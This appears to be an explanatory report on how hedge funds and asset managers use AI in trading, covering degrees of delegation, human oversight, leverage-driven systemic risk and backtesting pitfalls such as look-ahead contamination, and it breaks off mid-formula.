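# Advanced AI in Trading and Asset Management: Adoption, Systemic Risk and Oversight

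## How investment firms work and where AI fits in

Investment firms buy and sell shares, bonds and other financial assets with their clients' money and their own. Computers have done much of this work for decades, and for about twenty years many firms have also used machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data. More recently, firms have started using large language models (LLMs) and AI agents. LLMs are AI models trained on large amounts of text to read and write language and code. AI agents use tools to carry out a series of actions, such as searching data, running code or placing orders. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models, and competing funds can rent the same ones.

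The three main questions are how much of their work investment firms have delegated to AI, what could go wrong across a whole market once many firms have done so, and who can notice trouble and stop it. The answers depend a good deal on the firm and on the step between an idea and a finished trade.

### Who trades

An asset manager invests other people's savings for a fee. Typical clients are pension schemes and households, and a typical product is the mutual fund, an investment pool that the public can buy into. US mutual funds held $23.6 trillion at the end of 2025, according to *Leverage in the Financial Sector*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's May 2026 stability report. Most mutual funds borrow little and keep to a published mandate.

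A hedge fund is a private investment pool for institutions and wealthy people, with far fewer limits on how it invests. It can borrow heavily and sell short, which means borrowing a share and selling it in the hope of buying it back at a lower price. The Federal Reserve put hedge funds' total assets, including those bought with borrowed money, at $13.7 trillion in the third quarter of 2025, nearly 15% more than a year earlier.

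Some of the largest hedge funds divide their capital among many separate teams, or "pods". According to *Multi-Manager Funds*, a guide from the investment consultancy Cambridge Associates, the firm gives each team money based on how well it expects that team to do, largely regardless of what the other teams own. The trader in charge then has full discretion within agreed limits.

A quantitative firm uses statistical models to choose most of its positions, while a discretionary firm relies on a manager's judgement. Many hedge funds and some asset managers are quantitative, and a multi-manager fund may have both quantitative and discretionary teams.

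Market makers quote a price at which they will buy and a slightly higher one at which they will sell, say $49.99 and $50.01, and make their money from the two-cent difference. People once updated those quotes by hand. Now, as Rauterberg and Mahoney describe, firms trading their own money use automated systems that follow predetermined strategies in milliseconds or less. In *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech he gave as a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, Hall (2024) recalled preparing several trades before the release of US jobs figures and then racing to send the right one. He said that no sensible human still expects to make money systematically that way.

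### One trade from start to finish

Take Harrow Pumps, an invented water pump maker whose shares trade at $50, and a hedge fund with $100 million of investors' capital. *From Deep Learning to LLMs* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides such a fund's work into data processing, prediction, portfolio optimisation and order execution, with a system that monitors all four.

The fund first gathers data: share prices, Harrow's accounts, transcripts of its calls with investors, and perhaps satellite pictures of its yard. Much of the work is cleaning the data. Somebody has to remove errors, such as a price of $500 that should have been $50.00, and record the day each number became public. If Harrow published its December accounts in March, a test that lets a model use them in January is worthless.

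The next step is research. An analyst suspects that when a pump maker's order backlog grows faster than its sales, its shares beat the market over the following month. The gap between the two growth rates is a signal, a measurement used to predict how an asset's price will move. The analyst runs a backtest, which tries a trading strategy on past data, and the result looks good. Harrow's backlog has just grown by 12% and its sales by 4%, and the model forecasts that its shares will beat the market by 1% next month. Traders call this kind of excess return "alpha".

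In portfolio construction, the fund decides how much of each stock to buy by weighing its forecasts for every stock against its limits. Suppose the fund allows no more than 2% of its capital in any one stock. It decides to buy $2 million of Harrow, or 40,000 shares, and to sell $2 million of index futures, contracts that pay the seller when the market falls. If the market drops 5% over the next month and Harrow drops only 4%, the fund loses $80,000 on the shares and makes $100,000 on the futures. Its net gain is $20,000, which is the 1% it forecast.

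Next the fund has to buy the shares. Suppose sellers are offering 2,000 at $50.00, 3,000 at $50.05 and 5,000 at $50.10. An order for 10,000 buys them all at an average of about $50.07, and the next buyer faces a price above $50.10. The change in price caused by an order is its price impact. Here it is small because Harrow has decent liquidity, meaning its shares can be traded in quantity without moving the price much. If sellers were instead offering 500 shares at $50.00, 500 at $50.50 and 9,000 at $52.00, the same order would cost about $51.83 a share. The added cost would be more than three times the forecast profit.

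The fund wants 40,000 shares, four times what is on offer. So it splits the order, perhaps buying 2,000 shares every fifteen minutes in twenty pieces, to give new sellers time to arrive. Buying slowly can also cost money, since the price may rise before the fund has finished.

Firms control risk throughout the investment process. The monitoring system that Cao and colleagues describe measures, for example, how much of the portfolio is in one industry. If the fund owns too many engineering firms, the system tightens the limits for the next round of portfolio construction. Hall argued that trading algorithms need built-in loss limits and human oversight from outside, including a kill switch, a blunter tool that immediately stops a trading system and cancels its open orders.

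### Four technologies

People often say "AI trading" for four rather different things.

The oldest form of automated trading is the fixed-rule algorithm, in which a person has written every instruction, such as "buy 2,000 shares every fifteen minutes until you have 40,000." *Regulatory Considerations Regarding Accelerated Use of AI in Securities Markets* (Lim, Singh and Stobo, 2025) notes that algorithmic trading is several decades old and estimates that it accounts for 30% or more of share trading across the regions it covers. Much of this trading needs no AI.

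In machine learning, people choose the goal and the market data, and the software works out the formula. The IMF wrote in October 2024 that financial institutions had used such methods for roughly twenty years. They range from simple regression, which fits a line through past data, to deep neural networks, which have many layers of learned weights that nobody can readily interpret. Simpler methods were long more common in fast trading. Hall cited a survey by the Dutch regulator AFM, which found that firms trading their own money mostly used regression, with few inputs beyond the state of the order book, recent price trends and volatility.

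LLMs let investment firms use text on a scale that earlier text-analysis tools could not match. An LLM can read Harrow's annual report, pull out the backlog figure, score the tone of the chief executive's remarks and write the code for the backtest. LLMs have been in mainstream use for only a few years.

Agents are the newest of the four. When asked whether backlogs predict returns, an LLM writes an answer, while an agent can also search the filings, write the code, run the backtest, look at the result and try something else. *The New Quant* (Fu, 2025) similarly distinguishes models that extract sentiment and events from text from agentic systems that coordinate tools for research, backtesting and execution. Both may use the same LLM. They differ largely in their permissions, which a firm can change in an afternoon.

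The table sets out what each technology could do for the Harrow trade. It shows possible uses, whether or not firms have adopted them.

| Stage | Fixed-rule algorithm | Machine learning on market data | LLM | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Rejects a $500 quote for a $50 share | Fills gaps in price records | Extracts the backlog from a report | Finds the filings and builds the dataset |
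| Research and signal | Flags any firm whose backlog outgrows its sales | Forecasts returns from hundreds of measurements | Scores management's tone; drafts backtest code | Proposes an idea, tests it and revises it |
| Portfolio construction | Caps each share at 2% of capital | Estimates how Harrow moves with other holdings | Checks a holding against the written mandate | Reruns the calculation and submits new positions |
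| Execution | Buys 2,000 shares every fifteen minutes | Predicts the next few seconds of prices | Turns a written instruction into a draft order | Chooses a method, then places and changes orders |
| Risk control | Halts trading at a set loss | Estimates the size of rare losses | Drafts the daily risk report | Investigates a loss and, if allowed, cuts the position |

Firms mix these freely. Hall understood in 2024 that some already used deep learning to discover signals and then traded on them with simpler, more predictable algorithms. An inspector who looked only at such a firm's execution software would miss the neural network that determines what it buys.

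The mixing also explains why estimates of AI use differ so much. The vast majority of hedge funds use AI in some capacity, according to the Alternative Investment Management Association, a hedge fund trade body cited in Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds deploy AI for speed gains in research*. Common uses are research, document summaries and meeting analysis. NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), a summary of work by the economists Chen, Sialm and Xu, counts only funds whose stated strategy uses AI to make predictions and generate trading signals. Those funds held about $12 billion in 2024, and their share of US hedge fund assets was between 1.2% and 1.4% from 2022 to 2024. Both findings can be right, because the first includes funds that only use AI to summarise meetings and the second misses funds that use AI but don't mention it in their strategy description.

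When the IMF consulted market participants in 2024, most were quite uncomfortable with AI generating and executing trades without oversight. They wanted a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each action before it happens.

### Leverage, and how trouble spreads

A bad forecast about Harrow costs one fund some money. The mistake usually affects others only if the fund traded with borrowed money.

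Leverage is the ratio of what a fund owns to its investors' capital. A fund with $100 million of capital that borrows $300 million and holds $400 million of unhedged shares has leverage of four. If those shares fall 5%, the fund loses $20 million, or 20% of its capital. It then has $380 million of shares and $80 million of capital, so its leverage has risen to 4.75. If its lenders or its own rules cap leverage at four, it can hold only $320 million of shares and has to sell $60 million into a falling market.

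In general, to return to its old leverage after a loss, a fund must sell assets worth the loss multiplied by (leverage minus one). At leverage of two, the same 5% fall costs $10 million and forces a sale of $10 million. A fund that has not borrowed does not have to sell unless its clients ask for their money back.

The fund's sales can also push prices down, an effect called price impact. Suppose the fund sells whatever it can, including shares that a second fund also owns, and their price falls by 1%. If the second fund has the same capital and leverage and holds only those shares, it loses $4 million and must sell $12 million of them, even if it never invested in Harrow Pumps. Systemic risk is the risk that trouble of this kind spreads until the financial system no longer works normally.

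Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel laureates among its founders, nearly collapsed in 1998 after Russia's financial crisis, and the Federal Reserve coordinated a rescue. Officials feared that a disorderly sale of the fund's positions might stop some credit and interest-rate markets from functioning for a day or longer.

Hedge fund leverage has reached its highest level since the data began in 2013, and a small number of funds account for much of it, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), an article on the Federal Reserve's November 2026 stability report. *Large hedge funds push leverage to post-pandemic high*, an undated trade-press article, reports that the ten largest US hedge funds held assets worth 23.9 times their equity at year-end. On the simple arithmetic above, a fall of little more than 4% in those assets would wipe out that equity, but many leveraged trades pair a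 purchase with the sale of a closely related instrument, so most price moves cancel out. The main danger for a fund with such trades is that the two prices drift apart or that its lenders withdraw.

Pods can also be forced to trade by small losses. A team that runs $200 million with a $10 million loss limit must close its positions after a 5% fall, even if it has good reasons to hold them. Aviva Investors' *Could the proliferation of short-term leverage strategies be the next hidden challenge* (2026) questions how diversified these platforms are, because their teams share stop-loss systems and depend on short-dated finance. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, saw signs of correlated activity among the platforms and warned that they could all try to exit their positions at once in a shock, according to Bloomberg Law's *Multi-Manager Hedge Funds Pose Risks, BOE’s Bailey Says*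 (2025).

The New York Fed credits hedge funds with correcting mispriced assets and supplying liquidity, but sees harm when they pull back rapidly. Automated trading has a similar record. The *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020), from the SEC, the US securities regulator, concluded that it had improved liquidity in normal conditions, but that some studies showed certain types could make periods of stress worse. The usual example is the Flash Crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. This evidence comes from real markets, but it concerns algorithms that predate LLMs. Hall warned that AI traders might amplify a shock, but he called his argument an extended thought experiment and said he was seeing nothing of the kind in the market at the time.

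## How much of the work firms hand to AI

Two funds can rent the same model and delegate very different amounts of work to it. One might let it summarise company reports while the other lets it choose shares. They differ in how far the software can go before a person has to step in, and four degrees of delegation cover most cases:

- Gathering: the AI finds, filters and summarises. It reports that Harrow's backlog grew by 12% and its sales by 4%, and a person works out whether that matters.
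- Proposing: the AI suggests an idea or a trade, for instance that the fund should buy $2 million of Harrow. Nothing happens until a person agrees.
- Acting within limits: the AI places orders or changes positions by itself, inside bounds that a person has set, such as 2% of capital in any one share. It usually has a human on the loop, meaning someone who watches and can intervene.
- Running alone: the AI chooses the strategy, the positions and their sizes, and nobody approves or supervises what it does.

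One firm can have systems at several of these degrees, so the table places each system separately.

| Firm and system | What the AI does | What people do | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citadel Securities, project monitor | Flags internal projects that may be in trouble | Run the projects | Gathering |
| Coatue, news processing | Sorts and translates foreign news | Judge what it means for the portfolio | Gathering |
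| ExodusPoint, Atlas | Helps with research and operations | Make the investment decisions, as far as the firm has disclosed | Gathering |
| Citadel, AI versions of teams | Researches independently | Form the investment thesis | Gathering |
| Bridgewater, suggested questions | Picks topics and assembles evidence | Choose which topics to pursue | Between gathering and proposing |
| Redding Ridge, loan portfolios | Drafts a whole portfolio | Revise and finish it | Proposing |
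| Man Group, AlphaGPT | Invents, codes and tests signals | Vet each signal in committee | Proposing |
| Bracket22, four agents | Research trades and argue against them | The founder makes the final decision | Proposing |
| Dealers' order routers | Choose trading venues and split orders | Set limits and supervise | Acting within limits |
| Bridgewater, AIA fund | Forms the views behind the fund's positions | Control risk; help with data and execution | Probably acting within limits |

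No system in the table is fully autonomous. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body for wholesale markets, found no AI that trades with full autonomy in those markets.

### Reading and searching

Much of the AI use that firms describe in public has little to do with picking investments. Citadel Securities, a market maker that shares a founder with the hedge fund Citadel, has built a system that monitors its internal projects. It combines official progress reports with Slack messages, meeting notes and code changes to find projects that are in worse shape than their rating suggests. The firm's chief operating officer for AI presented the results at a New York conference in October 2026. *Citadel Securities, Two Sigma and Bridgewater Detail AI Use Cases* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the team rebuilt three years of records and ran the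 monitor over them. Of 100 green-rated projects that it flagged, 18 slipped to yellow or red within three months, compared with 10 of 100 that it did not flag.

Flagged projects were therefore nearly twice as likely to run into trouble, though 82 of every 100 were fine. If the figures are raw counts from two groups of 100, luck alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in ten. The result also comes from a backtest, and a live trial might go worse. The team also found that splitting the material among specialist agents, and having other agents review their findings, produced more than twice as many useful project updates as a single model working alone.

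Coatue, a hedge fund, breaks investment research into small tasks and asks whether ordinary software, machine learning, an agent or a person should do each one. Its head of AI gave the example of Korean-language news about semiconductors, which needs to be collected, filtered, translated and checked against the firm's own research. A simple rule may do one of these steps better than a large model, while a person may still be needed to work out what the news means for the portfolio. Coatue's AI systems also get some context from decades of notes the firm has kept on its decisions and how they turned out.

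Adoption figures can overstate how much work firms hand to AI. ExodusPoint, a multi-manager fund with about $15 billion, is building Anthropic's Claude models into Atlas, its internal AI platform. According to Hedgeweek's *ExodusPoint partners with Anthropic*, more than 80% of staff use Atlas every week, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, saves the operations team about four analyst hours a day. Four hours is half of one person's working day. Someone who asks for one summary a week counts toward the 80% as much as someone who spends the week building a forecast with the tool. Millennium, another multi-manager fund, has worked with Anthropic on an AI risk analyst.

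Citadel has gone further. Some of its investment teams have built AI versions of themselves that can do independent research, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance*. But Citadel encourages its fundamental teams, which study companies, to use AI to challenge ideas and prepare for meetings, and does not want AI to come up with the investment thesis. An AI copy of a Harrow analyst could go through a company's accounts, look for weaknesses in the case for buying and draft questions for the chief executive.

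That boundary is hard to maintain in practice. If the copy finds twelve objections to Harrow and only two to a rival pump maker, it has more or less given the analyst a recommendation.

### Bridgewater's artificial investor

Bridgewater, which managed $92 billion in September 2025, invests mainly on its view of whole economies. Its founder, Ray Dalio, had staff write down the reasoning behind each trade, and the rules of its first bond trading system fill a legal pad from 1980, according to Wallstreetcn's *桥水的“AI改革”*, a Chinese article on the firm's agents. Over the decades those notes grew into what Bridgewater calls an expert system, in which people supply the understanding of cause and effect and computers apply it. The firm set up AIA Labs in 2023, and Bridgewater's *AIA Labs* describes the lab's larger aim as building "a fully artificial investor that can outcompete humans".

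Hundreds of Bridgewater's investors use the Pocket Analyst Tool (PAT), built by the firm's AIA Labs, every day. *How Bridgewater's AIA Labs Built PAT* (McManus, Ran and Weight, 2026) describes it as an automated analyst that does hours of exploratory research in minutes. An investor might ask whether a conflict in the Middle East will repeat earlier oil supply shocks. Wallstreetcn explains that one agent discusses the question with the investor, including whether the data are good enough or another angle is worth exploring. A second agent turns the resulting plan into Python code. The investor receives an interactive report but never sees the code, and so could mistake the result of a programming error for a finding. Bridgewater tries to prevent this by making the agents plan before they act, checking the code automatically and requiring reproducible results.

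Bridgewater is also building a system that suggests questions to investors, whereas with PAT the investor asks the question. The system draws on Vault, a store of more than 100 million documents from 135 external sources, along with internal research and discussions. Robinson reports that agents present investors with topics, summaries and supporting evidence, and that the investors choose which topics to pursue. Their findings go back into Vault for later research. Vault also supports AI-generated economic forecasts and investment signals.

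Bridgewater also runs a separate fund based on the lab's models. It tried the approach from late 2023 with about $100 million from its main fund, then opened the new fund in July 2024 with almost $2 billion from more than half a dozen clients. Basak (2024) reports in *Bridgewater starts $2 billion fund that uses machine learning for decision-making* that machine learning was to be the primary basis of the fund's decisions. The fund began with Bridgewater's own technology, and the firm planned to add models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity. HedgeCo.Net's *Bridgewater* gives a reported figure of more than $5 billion for the strategy, which would be roughly a twentieth of the firm's assets.

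Institutional Investor reports that in Bridgewater's AIA fund, people train the machine and it determines the rules, whereas in the firm's other strategies, AI helps people turn their own intuition into rules.

It is less clear whether anyone checks each trade. Greg Jensen, who runs the fund, told Basak that people would help with risk management, data and trade execution. The Wealth Advisor, a trade publication, reports that AI drives the whole process from the first idea to the executed trade, while people control risk and can use a manual kill switch. In the second account, the models trade on their own within limits. If the help with execution that Jensen described includes approving every order, the models only propose trades and have less freedom than the publicity suggests.

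### Systems that propose

Man Group, the world's largest listed hedge fund firm, has the best-documented system of this kind. In July 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Man Group Says Agentic AI Is Now Devising Quant Trading Signals* reported that the firm's quantitative equity unit, Man Numeric, had begun using an agent called AlphaGPT, which imitates how the unit's researchers work. It searches data for an idea, writes the code for a signal and runs the backtest. According to AI Street's *Inside Man Group's AlphaGPT*, people first see the work after all three steps are finished, and the result then goes through the same committees as human research. The agent produces a workable idea in minutes, while a person would take days.

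By the time Hedgeweek covered the system, Man Group had approved several dozen of its signals for live trading. In a May 2026 talk at Anthropic's developer conference, *Building signals that trade themselves*, Fernando (2026) confirmed that signals that AI had researched, tested and proposed were trading real money. About 750 of the firm's developers and quantitative researchers now use Claude Code with more than 100 "skills", which teach it how the firm's researchers work.

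The firm's chief technology officer, Gary Collier, has stressed that human committees still vet these ideas, and said in WatersTechnology's *Man Group sees alpha-generating strategies from agentic AI* that there is no straight-through process. But approving a signal is different from approving each trade. Suppose AlphaGPT had discovered the link between order backlogs and returns. The committee would study the idea, the code and the backtest, and vote once. A typical quantitative fund could then use the signal to help decide to buy Harrow this month and a valve maker the next, with no further vote. Ordinary code would do the trading, because AlphaGPT writes its signals as fixed rules.

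Redding Ridge, a credit business owned by the investment firm Apollo, has AI draft whole portfolios. Preparing a proposed portfolio of 200 to 400 loans and other credits used to take two or three days of work with legal documents and spreadsheets. Robinson reports that software from Rowspace now gets the portfolio 80% to 90% complete in minutes, and portfolio managers finish it. Robinson has also written about an AI at Balyasny, a multi-manager fund, that beat the market's odds on merger deals. A firm can rely on a forecast like that heavily or very little when making a decision.

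Bracket22, at the other end of the size range, has one human employee, Brian Kelly, who closed a cryptocurrency fund in early 2025 and now trades his own money with four agents. Desmond tests quantitative strategies, Steffi reads price charts, Doocy argues against each trade, and Houston coordinates the others and reports their disagreements to Kelly, who makes the final decision. He estimates that the agents cost $30,000 to $40,000 a year, compared with about $5 million for his old firm, according to Wallstreetcn's *关掉“古法研究型”后，他用AI Agent做了一家“AI时代对冲基金”*. He has not published his returns.

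Chris Taylor, a partner at a London quantitative trading firm, says that agents cannot do "effective idea generation". In Hedgeweek's *No, AI isn't lowering the barrier to entry for quant hedge funds*, he argues that models learn from text containing few if any examples of good research into trading signals and an enormous number of bad ones. He finds agents most useful for exploring and carrying out ideas from experienced researchers. Man Group's several dozen signals, which a professional committee approved, are evidence against the claim that agents cannot produce any good ideas, but they do not show that the ideas were original or how much money they make.

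### Systems that act

FMSB sorts AI in trading by how close it gets to the market. Support tools, which might turn a client's chat message into a trade ticket, are the furthest away. AI that supplies inputs to an ordinary trading algorithm, such as price and volume forecasts, is closer. Practitioners mentioned this use most often. AI in the trading system's own logic is the closest, for example an order router that chooses where to trade and how to split a large order.

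Many firms ran such routers at scale before the recent advances in AI. A router may make thousands of choices a day without human approval, but each choice is small. It can choose which exchange to send an order for 2,000 Harrow shares to, but it cannot decide to buy another company's shares instead. Controls outside the AI block any order that breaks limits on price, order size or position.

FMSB uses a hypothetical currency dealer to show how a firm might combine these models. Language models turn news and central bank statements into signals. Other models predict prices and estimate trading costs. Reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, then adjusts the prices the dealer offers clients. The dealer uses the language models several steps before quoting a price because they are too slow to use later in the process.

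Asset managers are also automating execution. Alex Voitenok, deputy chief investment officer of the asset manager Acadian, spoke about AI-driven execution under human oversight when Lyudvig interviewed him for *AI Expands Scope of Buy-Side Trading* (2026).

In these examples, the AI with the most freedom to act has the narrowest task. Language models can work on a much wider range of problems, but firms mostly don't let them place orders. In February 2026, FMSB believed that nobody used generative AI directly in trading. Man Group's AlphaGPT isn't used directly in trading either, but it still influences what the firm buys.

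### Firms that train their own models

A fund that rents a frontier model can restrict it with instructions and permissions, and some firms also change the model itself. In *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, a team from Bridgewater's AIA Labs tested leading models on six filtering tasks that its investors do every day, such as deciding whether a news article is worth reading. With a one-line description of each task, the models agreed with the investors about half the time. Careful instructions from the investors raised agreement to the mid-70s in percentage terms, and the best model reached 78.2%. The investors wanted at least 80% before they would trust a system in their daily work.

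The investors could not fully explain their own judgement, so the team trained a model on examples. It started with Qwen3-235B, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and bought labels from non-experts. Many of those labels were wrong. The team then trained a model on the faulty data and looked for examples where the model's answers still differed from the labels it was trained on. It sent only those examples to Bridgewater's experts, whose time is expensive. After further training on the cleaned data, the model scored 84.7% on examples the team had held back, at less than a tenth of the running cost.

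The competing models in this test date from early 2026 or before, so the gap may have closed. Bridgewater wants a model with its own investors' taste, because a model that every fund can rent gives none of them an advantage. Robinson reports that D. E. Shaw, Point72 and Ares have been hiring people to put investment know-how into AI. The founder of the Chinese quantitative fund High-Flyer went further and started DeepSeek, which builds general-purpose models.

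### What the surveys count

Regulators have little evidence of how commonly firms hand work to AI. In June 2026, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) said in *Agents of change* that trading firms for now mostly use autonomous AI for "lower-risk operational tasks, such as research", but that this could change quickly. Her evidence is the FMSB review.

That review draws on discussions with practitioners at FMSB's member firms, but it doesn't say how many firms were interviewed or give percentages, so no figure supports "mostly". It concentrates on AI that influences prices, execution or dealing with clients, and largely leaves out research. It is therefore decent evidence that established wholesale firms were not letting AI trade unsupervised in early 2026, but weak evidence of how much research they had delegated. FMSB's members also have a stake in how the review describes their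 use of AI, since it goes on to find no clear need for separate AI rules.

The label "lower-risk" also may not fit every research agent. One that summarises a broker's note can do little harm, but one that invents a signal for a large fund can affect thousands of trades.

Broader surveys report higher figures. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 52% of finance firms already use agentic AI, according to a news report carried by Euronext. That figure covers all of finance, so it counts a bank that uses an agent to answer customers' emails the same as a hedge fund that uses one to pick shares. Like the hedge fund industry's finding that nearly all funds use AI in some capacity, it doesn't show what the AI may do without permission.

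### When a person approves every trade

Suppose the fund considering Harrow requires a portfolio manager to approve every order. Overnight, an AI reads the filings of 400 engineering companies, chooses backlog growth as its criterion and picks Harrow. It writes a two-page case citing five documents and recommends buying $2 million of shares. The manager reads the case, finds nothing wrong and approves the order. The fund has a human in the loop, but it is unclear whether the manager or the AI decided to buy Harrow.

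The manager is accountable for an AI system's mistakes. FMSB wants every system to have a clear human owner and says that responsibility cannot lie solely with a model. This makes clear who has to explain a loss, but it does not establish what caused the trade.

One way to judge how much of the work a firm has handed to AI is to imagine replacing the manager or the model. Suppose a model analyzes company filings and proposes trades, and the manager approves 95 of every 100. A different manager might reject a different five, and the portfolio would look much the same. A different model, used to look for something else in the same filings, might propose 100 different trades. By this measure, the AI chose the portfolio, subject to the manager's veto.

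A sceptic would reply that managers already work this way with good human analysts. The manager sees one question, a few documents and a suggested position size, and usually says yes, but nobody concludes that the analyst runs the fund. The high approval rate may even show that the manager is in control, because the analyst has learned what she will reject.

I think the comparison holds only while the manager can do what a boss normally does.

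She can ask a human analyst what he left out, and she may have a second analyst who disagrees. Human analysts also send her only a handful of proposals a week, whereas an agent that needs minutes for each idea can send her more than she has time to check.

The evidence is harder to check than the argument. Even Bridgewater's specially trained model answered about 15% of test items wrong. A manager wastes only a minute on a useless article that such a filter lets through, but if it drops the article reporting that Harrow's largest customer has postponed its orders, she never learns that the article existed.

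A manager who can only accept or refuse the proposal also can't change the size of the holding. If Harrow falls by 20%, a $2 million holding loses $400,000, while a $500,000 holding loses $100,000.

So the manager decided whether to make this trade, but the AI made most of the other decisions. She decides more if she chooses the question, sees the ideas that the AI discarded, looks for evidence elsewhere and sets the size of the trade herself. Redding Ridge's managers keep some of this control by reworking the draft portfolio. But a manager can end up deciding less even if the rules stay the same. Hedgeweek reports that Greg Bond, Man Group's chief investment officer, warned of "cognitive surrender", in which staff come to depend too heavily on what AI produces.

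Rejection counts would help show which kind of approval a firm has. A committee that approved 40 of 45 AlphaGPT signals would be doing a very different job from one that approved 40 of 4,000.

### Why the public evidence is skewed

Firms talk about their use of AI when it helps them. Quantitative funds used to keep quiet about it, and Robinson thinks a big reason for the change is that they now compete with AI laboratories for mathematicians and computer scientists. Bridgewater, for example, ends its description of its artificial investor by inviting readers to apply for a job. Recruiters estimate that first-year pay for people with machine-learning doctorates runs from $450,000 to $650,000 and sometimes reaches $800,000, according to Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds expand AI research investment amid intensifying talent war*. Qube Research & Technologies, a trading firm, sponsors more than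 70 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers.

Suppliers also want publicity, so their events are unlikely to encourage speakers to dwell on failures. Man Group described its AI signals at Anthropic's conference, and Bridgewater presented PAT at an event run by LangChain, which sells software for building agents.

Firms keep their profitable methods secret, because a signal usually stops working once enough rivals trade on it. Citadel Securities loses little by describing its project monitor to a hall full of competitors, but it would be foolish to describe a profitable pricing model. The public record therefore probably overstates how well AI works and may understate how close it has come to trading decisions.

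Some firms' claims about using AI are false. In March 2024 the SEC settled cases against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over statements about their use of AI. Delphia had said that it used its clients' data to make its AI better at picking investments, but the SEC found that it had no such capability. Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings. Both sold services to ordinary savers, so the cases are weak evidence of how honest large hedge funds are with their professional clients.

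Legal notices are worded more carefully than advertising, but they are biased towards broad wording. Bridgewater says that its AI systems manage billions of dollars and generate alpha. The risk notice below that claim says that AI output will inevitably contain errors and that the firm "may" use AI tools directly for investment decisions. Lawyers choose "may" to cover whatever a firm does now and anything it might try later.

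## Whether an AI's investment results show skill

Firms decide how much money and freedom to give an AI largely by looking at its results. If a backtest overstates a signal's performance, the fund puts too much money into that signal. Someone may also stop checking a trading agent's orders after a few lucky months.

Look-ahead contamination occurs when a model is tested on past events whose outcomes were in its training data. Overfitting means fitting a strategy to accidents in past data, which easily happens when a firm tries many strategies and keeps the best one. Both errors make a strategy look better in a backtest than it is. A confident factual error occurs when a model gives a forecast high confidence because it relies on a wrong fact or misses a relevant one, and the losses often come later, when real money is invested.

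### Testing a model on a past it has read about

An LLM asked in 2026 how it would have traded in March 2020 already has information about what happened that month, as ThinkAdvisor (2026) points out. A fund can't fix this by cleaning its data, because the model's training covered the crash, even if the fund shows it nothing dated after February 2020.

*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) proposes a way to remove the effect of a model's memory from its trading decisions. The method runs the model twice for each decision. The first prompt contains a summary of recent prices. The second contains only the stock's name and the date, with an instruction worded to draw out whatever the model remembers. If a possible answer scores c in the first run and m in the second, its corrected score is (1 + α)c − αm, where α is larger when the model seems unusually sure about that stock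 on that date. Suppose "buy" scores 2 and "sell" scores 1 in the first run, and they score 3 and 0 in the second. With α at 0.5, both corrected scores are 1.5, so by this method the preference for buying came entirely from memory.

The team tested five small models on Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Netflix and Amazon from 2010 to 2020. The Chinese model Qwen2.5-14B turned $100,000 into $1.09 million trading Nvidia, but into only $237,000 after the correction, a drop of 78%. Across the five stocks, the average drop was 45% for Qwen, 19% for Microsoft's Phi-4 and 67% for the worst-affected model. When the models traded over 2025, after their training had ended, the same correction changed Qwen's results by less than 2% on average and left Phi-4's unchanged. This suggests the correction mostly removes memory, though nobody can say exactly how much of each drop came from removing memory and how much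 from removing sound reasoning.

Hindsight also affected the choice of stocks. Anyone who bought Nvidia in 2010 and held it would have ended with $1.38 million, more than Qwen made with its memory intact. Uncorrected Qwen trailed buy-and-hold on all five stocks.

A simpler remedy is to hide the names. Li and colleagues replaced every ticker and company name with a label such as "ticker 1" and ran eleven models on a fund that tracks the S&P 500. They measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return above cash divided by its volatility (the typical size of its ups and downs). Hiding names lowered the ratio for four models and raised it for seven, whereas removing an unfair advantage would be expected to lower it. It also made the backtest a worse guide to which models would do well in 2025, as the correlation between the backtest and 2025 rankings fell from 0.78 to 0.55.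 Telling the models firmly not to use hindsight lowered the correlation to 0.48, while subtracting the memory raised it to 0.85. The labels hid names but not dates, and a model may still recognise an event from other details, as one did with a famous hoax in a market experiment.

The cleanest test uses only data from after the model's training cutoff. *StockBench* (2025) did this with prices and news from March to July 2025, and found that models that did well on financial questions did not necessarily trade well. The training data of a model built in 2026 may include those months, so the benchmark constantly needs new data. Li and colleagues consider the period after the cutoff too short for reliable conclusions, but extending the test further back would include data the model may have been trained on.

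A few researchers have avoided this choice by training models only on text from before a given date. *DatedGPT* (2026) had such models rate 61,290 news headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral for the company's shares. When the score was one standard deviation higher, the next day's return was about 0.28 to 0.30 percentage points higher. The figure was 0.26 to 0.35 for ordinary models, whose training data could have included the outcomes. So language models can extract useful information from news even when their training data doesn't include what happened next. On a $50 Harrow share, the effect is about 14 cents, before the cost of trading every day.

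Contamination can also affect a signal that contains no language model. AlphaGPT's signals are fixed rules, but a language model proposed them, and its training data may have included which ideas made money in the 2010s. A backtest on the 2010s would then confirm what was already in that data. None of these experiments measures that effect.

### The best of 1,000 worthless strategies

Suppose an agent invents 1,000 worthless strategies and tests each on five years of data. Their true Sharpe ratios are all zero, but the measured ones scatter around zero by luck. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of years, or about 0.45 over five years. If the results are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of the 1,000 will on average be 3.24 standard errors above zero, which is a Sharpe ratio of about 1.45. A fund with 10% volatility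 would have to beat cash by 14.5% a year to match it.

David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed a remedy in 2014, the deflated Sharpe ratio. Instead of comparing a strategy with zero, it compares the strategy with the best result that luck would produce:

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) ÷ √(1 − γ₃SR + (γ₄ − 1)SR²/4)]

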